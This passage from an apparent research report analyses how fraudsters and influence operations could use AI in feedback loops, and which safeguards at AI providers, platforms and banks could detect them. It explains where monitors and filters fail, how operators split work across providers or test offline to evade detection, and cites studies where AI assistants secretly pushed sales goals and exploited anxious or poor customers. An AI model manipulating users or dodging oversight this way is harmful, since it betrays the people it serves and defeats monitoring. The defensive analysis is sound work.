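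The Poipet network ran investment, romance, gambling and police-impersonation scams at the same time, and some of its workers used dating profiles to introduce fake investments. OpenAI writes that such groups use whatever they think will deceive people most effectively. The network was running a campaign loop if it moved staff to the scams that brought in the most money, but not if managers just followed hunches or copied their neighbours. The published evidence fits either explanation.

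None of these cases shows how much extra money came from the adaptation. Messages from the Date Bait scammers suggested that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify this. Even if the figures are right, there is no similar scam with fixed scripts to compare them with.

### Influence operations with little audience feedback

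The operation in Bangladesh was almost entirely open-loop. One person used a program to request 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image descriptions at a time, and a second program to schedule YouTube videos a month or more in advance. The Kenyan operator asked for exactly 50 tweets per batch and used the same template to advertise shops. The offers to American officials were more personal, and one drew on screenshots of the recipient's LinkedIn profile, but OpenAI found no sign that anyone had replied.

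In several operations, feedback came from managers instead of the audience. A Russian-linked user writing about African politics received edits and detailed comments from a boss. In the Central African Republic, a Russian operator used Claude to score employees' articles and recommend whom to keep. A campaign defending an alleged Russian cult leader in Argentina required 20 posts a day from each fake account and daily progress updates. Feedback like this can make an operation very good at pleasing managers without making it more persuasive.

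The Malaysian platform had dashboards that tracked likes and views, but its thousand or so fake accounts produced many of those views, and a client could set how many artificial views a politician should receive. The dashboards therefore partly measured whether the platform had delivered the fake views a client ordered. They would have measured voters' reactions, which a campaign loop needs, only if the operators had separated the real views from the fake ones. Anthropic found no evidence that the operation had reached authentic communities.

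Even real audience figures can be misleading. A user linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, had ChatGPT write seven tweets from one prompt, and six accounts on X posted six of them. The most-viewed tweet got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while the least-viewed got 57 on an account with 827. An operator who copied the style of the most-viewed tweet would mostly learn which account had more followers. Braun and Schwartz found the same kind of error in advertising tests. To avoid it, the operator would have to assign tweets to accounts at random many times, or compare each tweet with the account's usual results.

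The Chinese operation against dissidents is harder to assess. A ChatGPT user associated with Chinese law enforcement edited status reports on what they called "cyber special operations", which apparently employed at least hundreds of people. According to these reports, operators posted abuse at the dissident Hui Bo, provoked him into arguing back and then filed thousands of complaints about his replies. This is a conversation loop intended to silence him rather than persuade him. OpenAI confirmed that X had restricted his account, but not that the complaints were why.

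The same user listed more than 100 tactics and recorded effects such as dissidents losing followers or posting less. The list may have come from years of trying tactics and keeping those that worked, or it may simply be a catalogue. One campaign, against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, later switched to a more idiomatic Japanese version of its main hashtag, perhaps because the results had been poor or perhaps just because someone had corrected the Japanese.

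The operation would in any case have had little data to learn from. One update recorded more than 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 received over 300 shares or comments, a success rate below 0.3%. Detecting a change that doubled this rate would take about 8,000 posts per version by the rule of thumb given earlier, so 50,000 posts would allow only about three comparisons. Views would give a faster signal, but many posts in the Takaichi campaign had hardly any.

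The clearest description of a campaign loop comes from the case of the Chinese posts about American data centres. Staff at what was probably a private company working for provincial governments asked ChatGPT to polish a work report about Facebook. The report proposed combining ordinary posts with paid advertisements, supported by "iterative testing of topics, formats and audiences". This shows that the operators understood the method, but not that they used it. The posts OpenAI found were on X, and most attracted little or no visible engagement there.

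Operators also write such reports to impress their superiors. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) describes operatives who used ChatGPT to report that news outlets had picked up their false stories and, in one case, that a member of the European Parliament had responded. OpenAI checked the campaigns' impact and found that those that placed stories in established media seemed to have reached more people than those that relied on fake accounts. An operator who measured reach would have had good reason to move staff from fake accounts to planted stories, but it is not known whether anyone did.

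Better text might have made little difference to some of this work. The Russian operation included a fake research centre in Latin America. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of the centre's published material was original research by local employees, who apparently did not know who they were working for.

### How an advertising platform can supply the loop

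A scammer who buys advertisements can use the platform's campaign loop instead of building one. The scammer supplies an advertisement, a budget and a goal, such as clicks. The platform shows the advertisement to some users, records who responds, predicts who else is likely to respond and shows it to more of those people. If the scammer reports payments to the platform, as shops report sales, the platform can look for people who are likely to pay instead of people who are likely to click.

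Suppose a fake investment firm advertises to 10 million people. Two per cent of them are drawn to promises of quick profits and click on 10% of such advertisements, while everyone else clicks on 0.5%. If the platform shows the advertisement 100,000 times at random, it gets about 690 clicks. If the platform learns to give half of those views to the interested 2%, it gets about 5,250. The wording is the same in both cases, and the scammer may know nothing about who is clicking or why.

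This loop selects people instead of messages. The chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained on simulated ratings learned to find the susceptible 2% of users in much the same way. In advertising, the loop can also continue after one scam ends. The platform treats a click as a sign of interest in quick profits, so it may show the user similar advertisements from other scammers, who then benefit from a click on someone else's advertisement.

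Reuters reported in November 2025 that, according to Meta's internal documents, users who clicked on scam advertisements were likely to see more of them, because the personalisation system tries to match advertisements to people's interests. Meta also projected in the documents that about 10% of its 2024 revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta replied that this estimate was rough and overly inclusive, and that the documents gave a selective view of its work against fraud.

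The dispute over revenue does not affect the description of how the system chooses advertisements, which matches what Braun and Schwartz found for legitimate advertising. Ad delivery is therefore the best-supported example of a campaign loop in real fraud, although it does not depend on a language model. It falls between deliberate misuse and drift. The scammer wants victims but did not build the optimiser, and the platform built it to sell advertising in general.

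Date Bait probably benefited from such a system. OpenAI considers the scam's targeted advertisements a key reason people responded to it, and judges that a scam's method of distribution matters a great deal however much AI the scammers use. But OpenAI could not see how the platform delivered the advertisements, so it is impossible to tell how many victims came from the scammers' choice of keywords and how many from what the platform learned.

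To measure this, a platform would have to compare learned delivery with random delivery of the same advertisements. It could not ethically do this with advertisements it knew to be fraudulent, but it could check whether users who received less personalised advertising in past experiments clicked on fewer advertisements that later proved to be scams.

### Swarms that test their own messages

Some researchers expect influence operations to build such loops themselves. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, define a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that keep lasting identities, coordinate towards shared goals, adapt to responses in real time, work across platforms and need little human oversight. With enough feedback, they write, a swarm could run "millions of micro-A/B tests", spread the winning versions at machine speed and improve far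 faster than people can.

Schroeder and colleagues contrast this with the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation whose staff ran fake Twitter accounts during the 2016 American election. 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues see this as an example of how relying on human labour makes an operation more expensive, slower and less able to revise its methods. They also note that the agency may have had other aims, such as spreading distrust.

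But the concentration of its audience is at least as much evidence of a distribution problem. If most users never see the posts, revising them faster will not help much. The Rybar tweets also suggest that a large following can matter more than the text. Schroeder and colleagues partly answer this objection by arguing that swarms could map online communities and win followers with tailored appeals. A swarm that succeeded would gain both an audience and the responses it needed for testing.

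Low response rates also limit how much can be learned from a large number of tests. Detecting a rise from 1% to 1.2% takes 43,500 views per version, so a million two-version tests would take 87 billion views. Smaller tests are possible, but each provides very little information. With the spread assumed in the earlier charity example, picking the better of two versions after 100 views each would raise the response rate by only about 0.02 percentage points on average.

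Small gains could still add up if the swarm pooled its results, and written replies contain more information than clicks. But in an earlier version of the paper, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that even self-optimising swarms cannot improve without measurable feedback, and they expect people to keep steering them in the near term. The claim about millions of tests is a forecast, not a description of an observed operation.

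Documents from the Chinese company GoLaxy, which researchers at Vanderbilt University made public in 2025, come closer to describing such a system. According to the researchers, GoLaxy collects social media data, builds psychological profiles of individuals and generates messages for fake personas that can adapt during a conversation. That would be a highly personalised conversation loop. GoLaxy denied building a bot network. The documents are evidence of what the company wanted to build or sell, but they don't show how people responded to it.

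The Malaysian platform is a reason to treat such descriptions with caution. Its Turkish developer marketed it as a "military-grade, AI-driven, real-time political operations ecosystem". It combined voter data with fake accounts and a fake news site, but much of its measurable output was artificial views. An earlier influence-for-hire service, which Anthropic described in 2025, automated more of its work, using Claude to make decisions as well as write content, but the case does not establish that results from earlier targets changed those decisions.

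One operation did run a fast, automated loop, but mostly against software. A Russian espionage group used AI agents to test its malware against security products, and to rewrite and rebuild it until none of them detected it. The agents got quick, exact results, and a failed attempt had almost no consequences. People respond slowly and inconsistently, and a target who becomes suspicious may not give the operator another chance.

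The same group automated its phishing. Its agents researched domains, sent emails and monitored which targets they had compromised, while a person revised the agents' instructions when needed. Anthropic does not say what prompted the revisions. If it was the success rate, this was a campaign loop in which a person made the updates.

### What AI companies and platforms cannot see

No campaign loops have been confirmed, but this is weak evidence that operators do not use them, because AI companies see prompts but rarely see outcomes. Anthropic writes that it loses sight of an influence operation once the operation goes live, and must then rely on public information and other companies. If the charity fraudster described earlier asks a model for four appeals on Monday and ten variants of one of them on Friday, the model's provider sees two ordinary requests for copy. It never sees the spreadsheet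 of payments that explains the second request.

Social media platforms and banks, by contrast, may see clicks, complaints or payments, but usually not the prompts behind a message. If a scammer's text changes and the response improves, a platform cannot easily tell whether the scammer learned from earlier results or just got lucky. Companies do exchange leads, and the investigation of the Poipet network began with one from WhatsApp. But linking two accounts to the same network does not establish a loop. Investigators would also need to know which version of a message people received, how they responded and what the operator changed next.

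Anthropic stopped several operations before they could build an audience, so the operators had few responses to learn from. The low engagement with these operations cannot show what they would have achieved if they had continued.

The companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic selected its most notable and novel ones, which probably makes misuse look more sophisticated than it usually is. But the most careful operators may never appear in a threat report, especially if they run open models on their own computers. ChatGPT refused to help plan the campaign against Takaichi, but the campaign apparently went ahead without it. The user's reports also mentioned experiments with DeepSeek and Qwen, Chinese models that people can run privately without the developers seeing their prompts.

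These biases skew the table in different directions, so its proportions are not estimates of how common each kind of loop is. The operators' own claims also vary in credibility. Scammers and propagandists have reason to exaggerate their success to their bosses, so an unflattering report, such as one that fewer than 150 of 50,000 posts did well, is more believable.

Better evidence could come from computers that police seize in raids on scam compounds. These might hold dated scripts, conversations and payment records from a single operation. Investigators could check whether scripts that brought in more money spread to other workers, and whether later targets paid more as a result.

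## Safeguards at AI providers

AI companies train their models to refuse harmful requests, filter the models' outputs and ban accounts that break the rules. Most of these checks examine a single output or conversation, and a campaign loop can pass all of them. Suppose the fraudster with the invented flood charity asks a chatbot for a friendly appeal on Monday and for ten variants on Wednesday, then on Friday pastes in a table of reply rates and asks for new versions of the best two. Real charities make the same three requests, and a model that refused any of them would be useless for ordinary marketing. The harm comes from the combination of requests and from the charity being fake, and a check on any single output would miss both.

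Stricter filters would help only a little. The commercial filters that Gressel and colleagues tested did not correctly flag any of the romance-baiting dialogues, and a message asking how someone slept probably contains nothing for a filter to detect. Training models to refuse has a similar limit. In Squire's marketplace test, many models collected the delivery fee, probably in part because nobody had told them that the job was a scam.

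### What a monitor would have to link

A monitor looking for a harmful campaign loop would need to connect several kinds of evidence:

- repeated variants of one message, especially over days or weeks
- response data that the user brings in from outside, such as reply rates, payments or the targets' own words
- revisions that move towards a harmful outcome, such as earlier or larger requests for money
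- signs of many targets, such as lists of names or one message adapted to dozens of people
- deception about identity, such as an account that writes as a flood charity in the morning and as a bank in the afternoon

The first, second and fourth describe competent marketing. Even the last can be innocent, because an agency may write for both a charity and a bank. Response data are the most important evidence that a loop exists, because without them the provider cannot tell whether a fraudster is learning from the responses or just wants more text.

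How much of this evidence a provider can connect depends on how widely it looks.

| What the monitor judges | What it can see | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| One output | Threats, explicit fraud, banned topics | Anything that depends on other messages |
| A conversation | Changes of tactic towards one target, pasted replies, growing demands | Other targets, and work done in other conversations |
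| An account | Variants and response data that return over weeks | Work divided among several accounts |
| Linked accounts | Wording, payment details or timing that accounts share | Other providers, private models, and responses that nobody pastes in |

Conversation loops are easier to detect. The False Witness scammers had ChatGPT translate their exchanges with targets, so a monitor would have had access to the whole loop and would only have needed to identify the lawyers as fake.

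Providers can link accounts at scale when they have reason to. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an operation that tried to extract the hidden reasoning of its models, apparently to help train rival ones. OpenAI connected more than 15,000 accounts to the operation, according to The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026). However, everything those operators wanted came from OpenAI's own models, whereas a fraudster wants payments, which arrive outside the provider's systems.

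Operators can also spread their work over several AI providers. In a 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI warn that Chinese companies that use American models' outputs to train their own divide these campaigns among providers and resellers so that nobody sees the whole. The same tactic would work for a persuasion campaign, which would need far fewer requests.

### Stateful monitoring

Stateful monitoring means recording activity across requests, conversations or accounts and assessing the overall pattern. The idea comes from defending image classifiers, which are programs that label pictures. A change to a photograph can be too slight for people to notice but still make the classifier mislabel it. An attacker who cannot look inside the classifier can find such a change by trial and error, submitting a picture, reading the label, changing a few details and resubmitting it. This is a closed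 loop with a machine as its target and the label as the outcome signal.

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, noticed that each picture in such a search closely resembles the ones before it. Their detector converts every picture an account submits into a short list of numbers, arranged so that similar-looking pictures get similar numbers, and stores the lists for a limited time. For each new picture x, it calculates

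d(x) = average distance from x to its k nearest neighbours among the account's stored pictures

and raises an alarm if d(x) falls below a threshold. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary pictures would trigger it. The provider then closes the account, and the attacker has to open another, which may take a new phone number or credit card. The aim is to make the search expensive, and the researchers measure success by how many accounts an attacker would use up. Adaptive attackers defeated early versions, and *Blacklight* (2020) found the first scheme vulnerable to persistent ones with several accounts.

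Optimising persuasion differs from attacking a classifier in three ways. A classifier's defender sees both the attacker's queries and the classifier's responses, whereas a language model's provider sees the fraudster's drafts but the targets respond elsewhere. The attacker must also query the classifier at every step of the search, while a campaign loop may contact thousands of people using only three or four requests to a model. Finally, honest users have little reason to submit hundreds of near-copies of one photograph, but copywriters routinely ask for near-copies of one text.

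Chen and colleagues point out that their detector cannot catch work that an attacker does offline on a substitute classifier. Detecting optimised persuasion has the same weakness, because an operator can test appeals on a simulated audience on a private computer.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, adapted the idea to language models, though for hacking instead of persuasion. They focused on attackers who split a task among many accounts so that each account's part looks like routine engineering. They cite a 2025 espionage case in which attackers used Claude in a similar way. Anthropic discovered that operation by piecing together evidence from separate sessions.

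Their monitor automates that work. It gives each request a suspicion score between 0 and 1, then groups the request with similar ones from all users. If the sum of the highest scores in a group passes a threshold, a language model checks whether the related conversations together form an attack. This check is slow, but about 99% of requests never need it and go through with almost no delay.

Brown and colleagues tested the stateful monitor on simulated traffic that mixed attacks with harmless conversations. With ten harmless conversations for each harmful one, it caught 81% to 87% of attacks and wrongly refused 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. A standard monitor that judged each conversation separately caught 75% at a similar error rate. At a ratio of a hundred to one, the stateful monitor caught 66% and the standard monitor 55%, both with an error rate of about 1.5%. The stateful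 monitor also caught attacks earlier. Its advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows, and a real provider's ratio is likely to be far higher than a hundred to one.

The method has a more basic problem when applied to persuasion. It adds up weak signs of suspicion, but a friendly charity appeal shows none, so the total stays at zero however many appeals the monitor groups together. The monitor would need a different score, perhaps one that rises when an account that requested variants comes back with results. The grouping step should transfer better, since ten versions of an appeal resemble one another no matter which accounts requested them.

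### Looking for manipulation in its effects and its wording

A provider or platform could also look for signs of manipulation in the people being targeted, without examining how the operator works. *Attractor Inversion*, presented by George, Iyer and colleagues at a machine learning conference in 2026, does this for steering by rewards. They fitted a very small neural network to people's choices in two games of the kind that Dezfouli and colleagues used, then used it to calculate where a player's preference would settle if the choices kept going unrewarded. The preference settled at −0.24 on a log-odds scale without steering and at +1.11 when an adversary controlled the rewards. If the scale gives the odds of choosing one particular option, the probability of choosing it rose from about 44% to 75%.

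George and colleagues propose an audit based on this value. An auditor would calculate it for each user from logs of past behaviour and investigate when it drifted outside the normal range for people who are not being steered. This approach is attractive for monitoring closed loops because the auditor never needs to see the operator's prompts.

The method suits a company that controls rewards and records every response, such as a game or shopping site, much better than one that sells access to a language model. It needs many choices from each person, with known outcomes, and a romance scam conversation provides neither. A clear difference between groups also does not show how often the audit would misjudge an individual, whose preferences might change for ordinary reasons.

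The players' values before any steering predicted how susceptible they would be. The correlation was −0.60, which accounts for a little over a third of the variation between people. George and colleagues see this as a way to identify people at risk in advance, but an operator with the same logs could use it to choose targets.

In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for manipulation in the replies of AI customer service assistants that a business had secretly given a sales goal. (This Jiang did not lead the AdLlama study.) In one example, a passenger who is very short of money wants an airline's advice on choosing between a refund of $420 and a voucher worth $150. Without a sales goal, the assistant recommended the refund all 20 times. When told to promote the voucher, it gave the customer's lack of money as a reason to accept the voucher.

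The researchers built 540 such decisions, recorded which option each of 15 models preferred, and then told the model to promote the other one. Each customer disclosed a difficulty, such as anxiety or lack of money, or stated the opposite, for example that money was no problem. Comparing these cases helps separate ordinary selling from selling that exploits the difficulty. Across the nine open models, telling the models to promote the other option raised the share of replies that did so from 14% to 54%. It also increased exploitation of the disclosed situation by 6.7 percentage points more for anxious customers than for calm ones, and by 10.4 points more for customers short of money than for those who were not.

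Of the 15 models, 14 followed the business's goal and 12 exploited anxiety or lack of money. The one that did not follow the goal, GPT-6.1 Sol, promoted the option in at most 2.1% of replies. Its developer's training may explain this, but the resistance may not extend far, since the related GPT-6.1 Sol Pro usually collected the advance payment in Squire's test. The voucher plainly conflicted with the customer's interest, while a seller asking for a delivery fee looks like normal business.

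Jiang and colleagues then trained small models to distinguish exploitative selling from other selling. On test sets with equal numbers of each, the best detector was 79% accurate when given only the reply and 83% accurate when also given the customer's message. Large models that had not been trained for the task were at most 62% accurate. The detector worked about as well on commercial models that were not used in its training.

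The detector was much worse at telling whether a business had set a goal at all. When the assistant had instructions to hide its goal, the detector ranked replies written with a goal above replies written without one in only 53% to 61% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Training on examples of hidden goals raised the 53% figure to 84%. This is a serious problem for a regulator or consumer group that sees only the chat. A provider that hosts the assistant can read the business's instructions, so it has less need to guess.

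For closed loops, the detector's more worrying weakness is that it handles unfamiliar vulnerabilities less well. It scored 73% on the same ranking measure when trained on three kinds of disclosure and tested on a fourth, compared with 84% for a detector trained on equally few examples of all four. A loop that optimises for payments keeps whatever works, including appeals to vulnerabilities missing from the detector's training data. The detector also missed more exploitation when the customer was vulnerable, perhaps because sympathetic and manipulative sentences share many words. All the tests used invented customers and single replies, so they did not include a loop or measure whether people would have followed the advice.

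### False alarms and lawful marketers

Even an accurate detector gives mostly false alarms when abuse is rare. Suppose a provider has a million accounts, of which 1,000 belong to abusers. A monitor detects 90% of the abusers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It produces

true flags = 1,000 × 90% = 900

false flags = 999,000 × 1% = 9,990

so only about one flag in twelve is correct. If a person took ten minutes to review each flagged account, the review would take about 1,800 hours, roughly a year's work for one employee. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, as in the image detector, almost half the flags would be correct. For nine in ten to be correct, the rate would have to fall to about 0.01%.

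Current monitors fall far short of that. The lowest error rate given above for Brown and colleagues' monitor was about 1.5% per conversation. If mistakes were independent, an honest user with 50 conversations would have about an even chance of at least one wrongful refusal. In practice, mistakes probably cluster on certain users, which spares most users but makes the service much worse for a few. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) argues that stateful defences for classifiers inherently trade detection against false alarms, so adjusting the threshold cannot remove the problem.

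Even perfect detection of optimisation loops would not be enough to identify abusive persuasion. Suppose that, of a provider's million accounts, 1,000 belong to fraudsters and 20,000 to lawful marketers, and that both groups use loops to test their messages. A monitor that flagged all the loops and only the loops would flag 21,000 accounts, more than 95% of them lawful. The two groups run the same loop but differ in purpose and deception, including whether the sender is who they claim to be and whether the target gets what they paid for.

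A provider has some evidence of whether a customer is a fraudster or a lawful marketer. It can see instructions to maintain a false identity, and it may find contradictory stories across an account's conversations. It may also be able to read the model's reasoning, where some of Squire's sellers noted that the exchange might be a scam. A monitor could pass such remarks to a reviewer. Other evidence has to come from outside the conversations, such as a marketing agency's proof of registration and the names of its clients. Jiang and colleagues suggest that platforms require businesses to declare their assistants' commercial goals. Declarations could clear many lawful marketers quickly, though they would not stop a fraudster with a convincing shell company.

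The harm done by a false alarm also depends on what the provider does next. Banning 10,000 honest customers would be unacceptable, but asking them to confirm their identity before they send another large campaign might be fine. A provider can therefore use a fairly weak detector to decide whom to question, as long as it requires much stronger evidence before banning anyone.

### Privacy and models without a provider

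To follow a whole loop, a provider has to keep people's conversations. Chen and colleagues' detector stores short lists of numbers instead of users' pictures, partly to protect privacy, and needs them only for a limited time. Persuasion loops are slower. A romance-baiting scam can take months to reach a payment, so a provider that deleted its records after two weeks would no longer have the start of the scam when the request for money came. Longer storage would catch more abuse, but it would also expose more honest users if the records leaked or a government demanded them.

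Monitoring also affects the targets. When a scammer pastes in a victim's messages, the provider receives family details and financial worries from someone who never agreed to its terms. A monitor that reads those messages may be the victim's only protection, but it also has to read the messages that honest users paste in from friends, patients and customers. Brown and colleagues' design limits the intrusion somewhat, because a language model reads across accounts only when a group of requests already looks suspicious.

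These safeguards don't apply to an open-weight model on a private computer, since only the operator sees the prompts. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) acknowledges that releasing a model's weights may allow people to remove any safeguards. Open models are good enough for much of the work, as Francis and colleagues found with romance scams.

Monitoring by commercial providers may mainly push capable operators towards open models. It still covers many other operators, including the scam-compound workers who told Gressel and colleagues that they relied on ChatGPT. Running a private model takes equipment and skill that a small operation may lack. Companies that rent out computers with open models already installed could also monitor for abuse, but a banned customer could run the same model elsewhere.

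### Manipulation in company safety frameworks

The largest AI companies publish frameworks that set out which dangerous abilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them. Google DeepMind (2025) added manipulation to its framework in September 2025. In the April 2026 version, a model reaches the manipulation threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" as people interact with it in particular high-stakes situations, and severe harm is likely to result. Google calls the threshold exploratory and expects it may change substantially. Safeguards for a model that reached it could include monitoring, user verification and action against accounts.

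This wording fits a conversation loop well but a campaign loop badly, because the people who receive a fraudster's emails never interact with the model. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) also describes the threshold as concerning direct interactions between people and AI. A model that is only moderately persuasive in conversation could still be very good at using a table of results to decide what to send the next thousand people.

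An early version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework listed persuasion as one of four risks to track, alongside cybersecurity, model autonomy, and chemical, biological and nuclear threats. OpenAI removed persuasion from the list in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The company now tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. It deals with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

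OpenAI's announcement did not explain which of the criteria persuasion failed. Closed loops would probably fail the last two, since people ran them before AI and they do harm gradually. That is a fair reason to leave them out of a framework for sudden catastrophes, but gradual harm can still be very large. The commentary *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objects strongly to the removal. OpenAI was still applying the 2025 framework in September 2026, when its *Path to Astra* rated a new model's cybersecurity abilities as critical. A revision is under way, but cyber risk prompted it, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

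Investigations can uncover more than automatic monitoring. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes how investigators traced AI-generated social media posts to a supposed research institute whose website contained copied and misattributed academic work. Monitoring prompts alone could not have established this. OpenAI banned the accounts promoting the institute. Anthropic's threat reports show that it also relies on investigations and bans. Such work is slow and depends on staff choosing the right lead, so it suits a few large operations better than thousands of small frauds.

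No published company evaluation seems to measure how much a model improves over repeated trials. The Google DeepMind experiments described earlier recorded people's views before and after a single conversation. On that basis, Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) concluded that the model manipulated people more effectively than material made without AI, but not significantly more than earlier models, and stayed below the threshold. Outside testers have mostly examined whether models are willing to try. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT and Claude models almost never agreed to argue for extreme causes such as radicalisation, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request.

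A single test can rank models in the wrong order. Suppose one model moves opinions by 8 points and cannot improve, while another starts at 6 points and gains 1 point from the results of each batch. The first looks more dangerous in the laboratory, but the second overtakes it after three batches. In a real case, a small Llama model caught up with GPT-4o once Hackenburg and colleagues gave it a reward model.

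A provider could directly measure how much feedback improves a model's ability to persuade. It would have the model write persuasive messages on a harmless subject, test them on consenting participants and revise them over several rounds. In half the runs, the model would see the true results. In the other half, it would see the same results shuffled among the messages. The number of revisions would be the same in all runs, so any difference between the two groups in a final round with new participants would come from learning what worked. That round would need a few thousand participants to detect a 2-point difference. King writes that Google DeepMind will next study how the ability to act as an agent affects manipulation, and this test would fit that work.

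## Safeguards at platforms, banks and in law

A model provider seldom learns how targets respond, and it has no control over an open model on a private computer. But every operator has to reach people and get something back from them. Phone companies, advertising platforms and banks can therefore interrupt a loop without knowing which model wrote the messages.

### Limiting contact

Sending limits slow a campaign loop because it needs many contacts. The fraudster with the invented flood charity needs about 43,500 contacts per version to detect a 20% improvement in payments. With 100 accounts that can each write to 50 strangers a day, comparing two versions takes more than 17 days. Comparing them by replies needs only about 1,700 contacts per version and takes less than a day. A limit therefore gives operators a reason to optimise for replies, which are a less reliable sign of what makes people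 pay.

A fraudster can get around a per-account limit by opening more accounts, so the limit works only if accounts are hard to obtain. Since February 2024, Google has required anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses to authenticate their domain and keep spam complaints low. Google later reported a 65% fall in unauthenticated messages, a figure that measures compliance with the rule rather than fraud. Singapore has gone further with text messages by requiring organisations, since 2023, to register before they can send texts under a name. Phones label unregistered senders as likely scams. The number of scams reported to the Singapore police still rose by 47% that year, but the registry may have reduced scams by text, since scammers can move to messaging apps that it does not cover.

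Advertiser verification applies the same idea to paid contact, where a platform's delivery system can find susceptible people for a scammer. Taiwan passed a law in 2024 that makes large platforms verify who is behind an advertisement. Reuters reported in December 2025 that scam advertisements on Meta's platforms in Taiwan fell sharply after verification began, but that some of the blocked advertisements went to users in other countries. Verification in one country can therefore protect its residents without shrinking the scam operation.

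These checks are a small burden for large companies, but a new charity or a one-person shop may wait days for approval. They also make it harder for dissidents and others with good reasons for anonymity to reach an audience.

### Delaying, blocking and blurring the outcome signal

Since October 2024, British payment firms have been able to hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 hours longer than before. The delay gives the customer time to ask someone else for advice. It hardly slows a system that learns from payments in a romance-baiting scam, where a payment may take two months to arrive anyway. It matters more in a scam that depends on panic, such as a call from a false police officer who wants money within the hour. The delay also inconveniences people making honest but unusual payments, such as a deposit on a house.

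Blocking payments reduces the fraudster's income but may not reduce what the fraudster learns about which appeals work. If a bank stopped half of all payments to the false charity and the fraudster counted only money received, the response rates would halve and a test would need about twice as many contacts. But a donor who still believes in the charity will probably write back to say that the bank refused the payment. The fraudster then learns that the appeal worked, and may also learn what triggered the block.

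Banks can also warn customers before a payment leaves the account. Commonwealth Bank of Australia introduced a tool in 2023 that compares the account details a customer enters with available data, according to CommBank's *Why human behaviour remains key to scam prevention*. A second check, Confirmation of Payee, compares the name the customer typed with the name held by the receiving bank. Banks in the euro area have had to offer a similar check since October 2025. A mismatch should alert donors to a fake charity that collects through a stranger's personal account, unless the fraudster has already given them an excuse for it. Honest businesses that trade under a name different from the one on their account will sometimes trigger the same warning.

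The bank's customers lost 76% less to scams in the second half of its 2025 financial year than at the peak in the first half of 2023. Zhang (张), in *“假扮受害者”“以骗制骗”*, a Chinese-language article on anti-scam technology, notes that the bank introduced several protections over that period. The fall is encouraging, but it doesn't isolate the effect of any one protection.

Advertising platforms could also give advertisers less detailed response data. Apple has done this since 2021 for privacy reasons, by requiring apps to get permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites, and by giving advertisers delayed, coarser reports of who bought something. In an experiment on Meta, Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues estimated that losing data about what people do outside the platform would raise the typical advertiser's cost of winning a customer by about a third. This is a rare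 measurement of how much one kind of feedback is worth. Honest advertisers would bear this cost too, and small ones would suffer most.

If a platform blurred its advertising data, a fraudster would lose the platform's help in finding likely payers, but could still learn which advertisements work by giving each one its own web address and counting payments privately. Blurring therefore weakens the platform's optimisation more than the fraudster's own. A platform could limit the effect on other advertisers by withholding detailed data only from new advertisers whose identity it has not verified.

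### Linking a campaign across companies

A fraudster who learns that one appeal works can keep using it after a platform closes the account that sent it. To stop this, companies have to recognise the same campaign when it returns. The wording is an unreliable sign because a model can rewrite it in seconds. Bank accounts, cryptocurrency wallets and web domains are harder to replace, so they are more reliable for matching records across phone companies, platforms and banks.

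Australian banks share reports through the Fraud Reporting Exchange, and one of them, CommBank, has cut the time it needs to change its fraud rules from days to minutes. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to keep public archives of their advertisements, where an investigator can sometimes see several versions of one scam side by side. The archives do not show the outcome signal, which is how many people paid after seeing each version.

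No published figures show how much shared reports slow an operator's learning. Sharing reports probably does more to get accounts closed sooner than to stop operators reusing a script that works. The main drawback is that mistakes spread. A customer wrongly suspected by one bank is inconvenienced, but if every bank receives the report and acts on it, that customer may be unable to open an account anywhere.

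### Who bears the loss

Companies have more reason to pay for these safeguards if they must pay for the fraud. Since October 2024, banks and other payment firms in Britain have had to reimburse most people who are tricked into sending a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms split the cost equally, so a bank that hosts a fraudster's account also loses money. In the United States, *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) cites a Senate investigation which found that the three largest banks that own the payment service Zelle reimbursed scam victims only 12% of the time in 2023.

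When a bank reimburses a victim, the fraudster still keeps the money and learns which appeal worked. Reimbursement therefore interrupts the loop only if the expense leads banks to stop more payments or close fraudsters' accounts sooner. It could also make customers less careful, although people who lose a relationship as well as their savings are unlikely to be indifferent to being deceived.

The British rule puts the cost on payment firms, even when the scam began with an advertisement. European Union negotiators tried to spread the cost more widely in a November 2025 deal on a new Payment Services Regulation. Under the deal, a platform that knew about fraudulent content and failed to remove it could have to compensate the banks that repaid victims. Financial advertisers would also have to show the largest platforms that they are legally authorised to offer their services.

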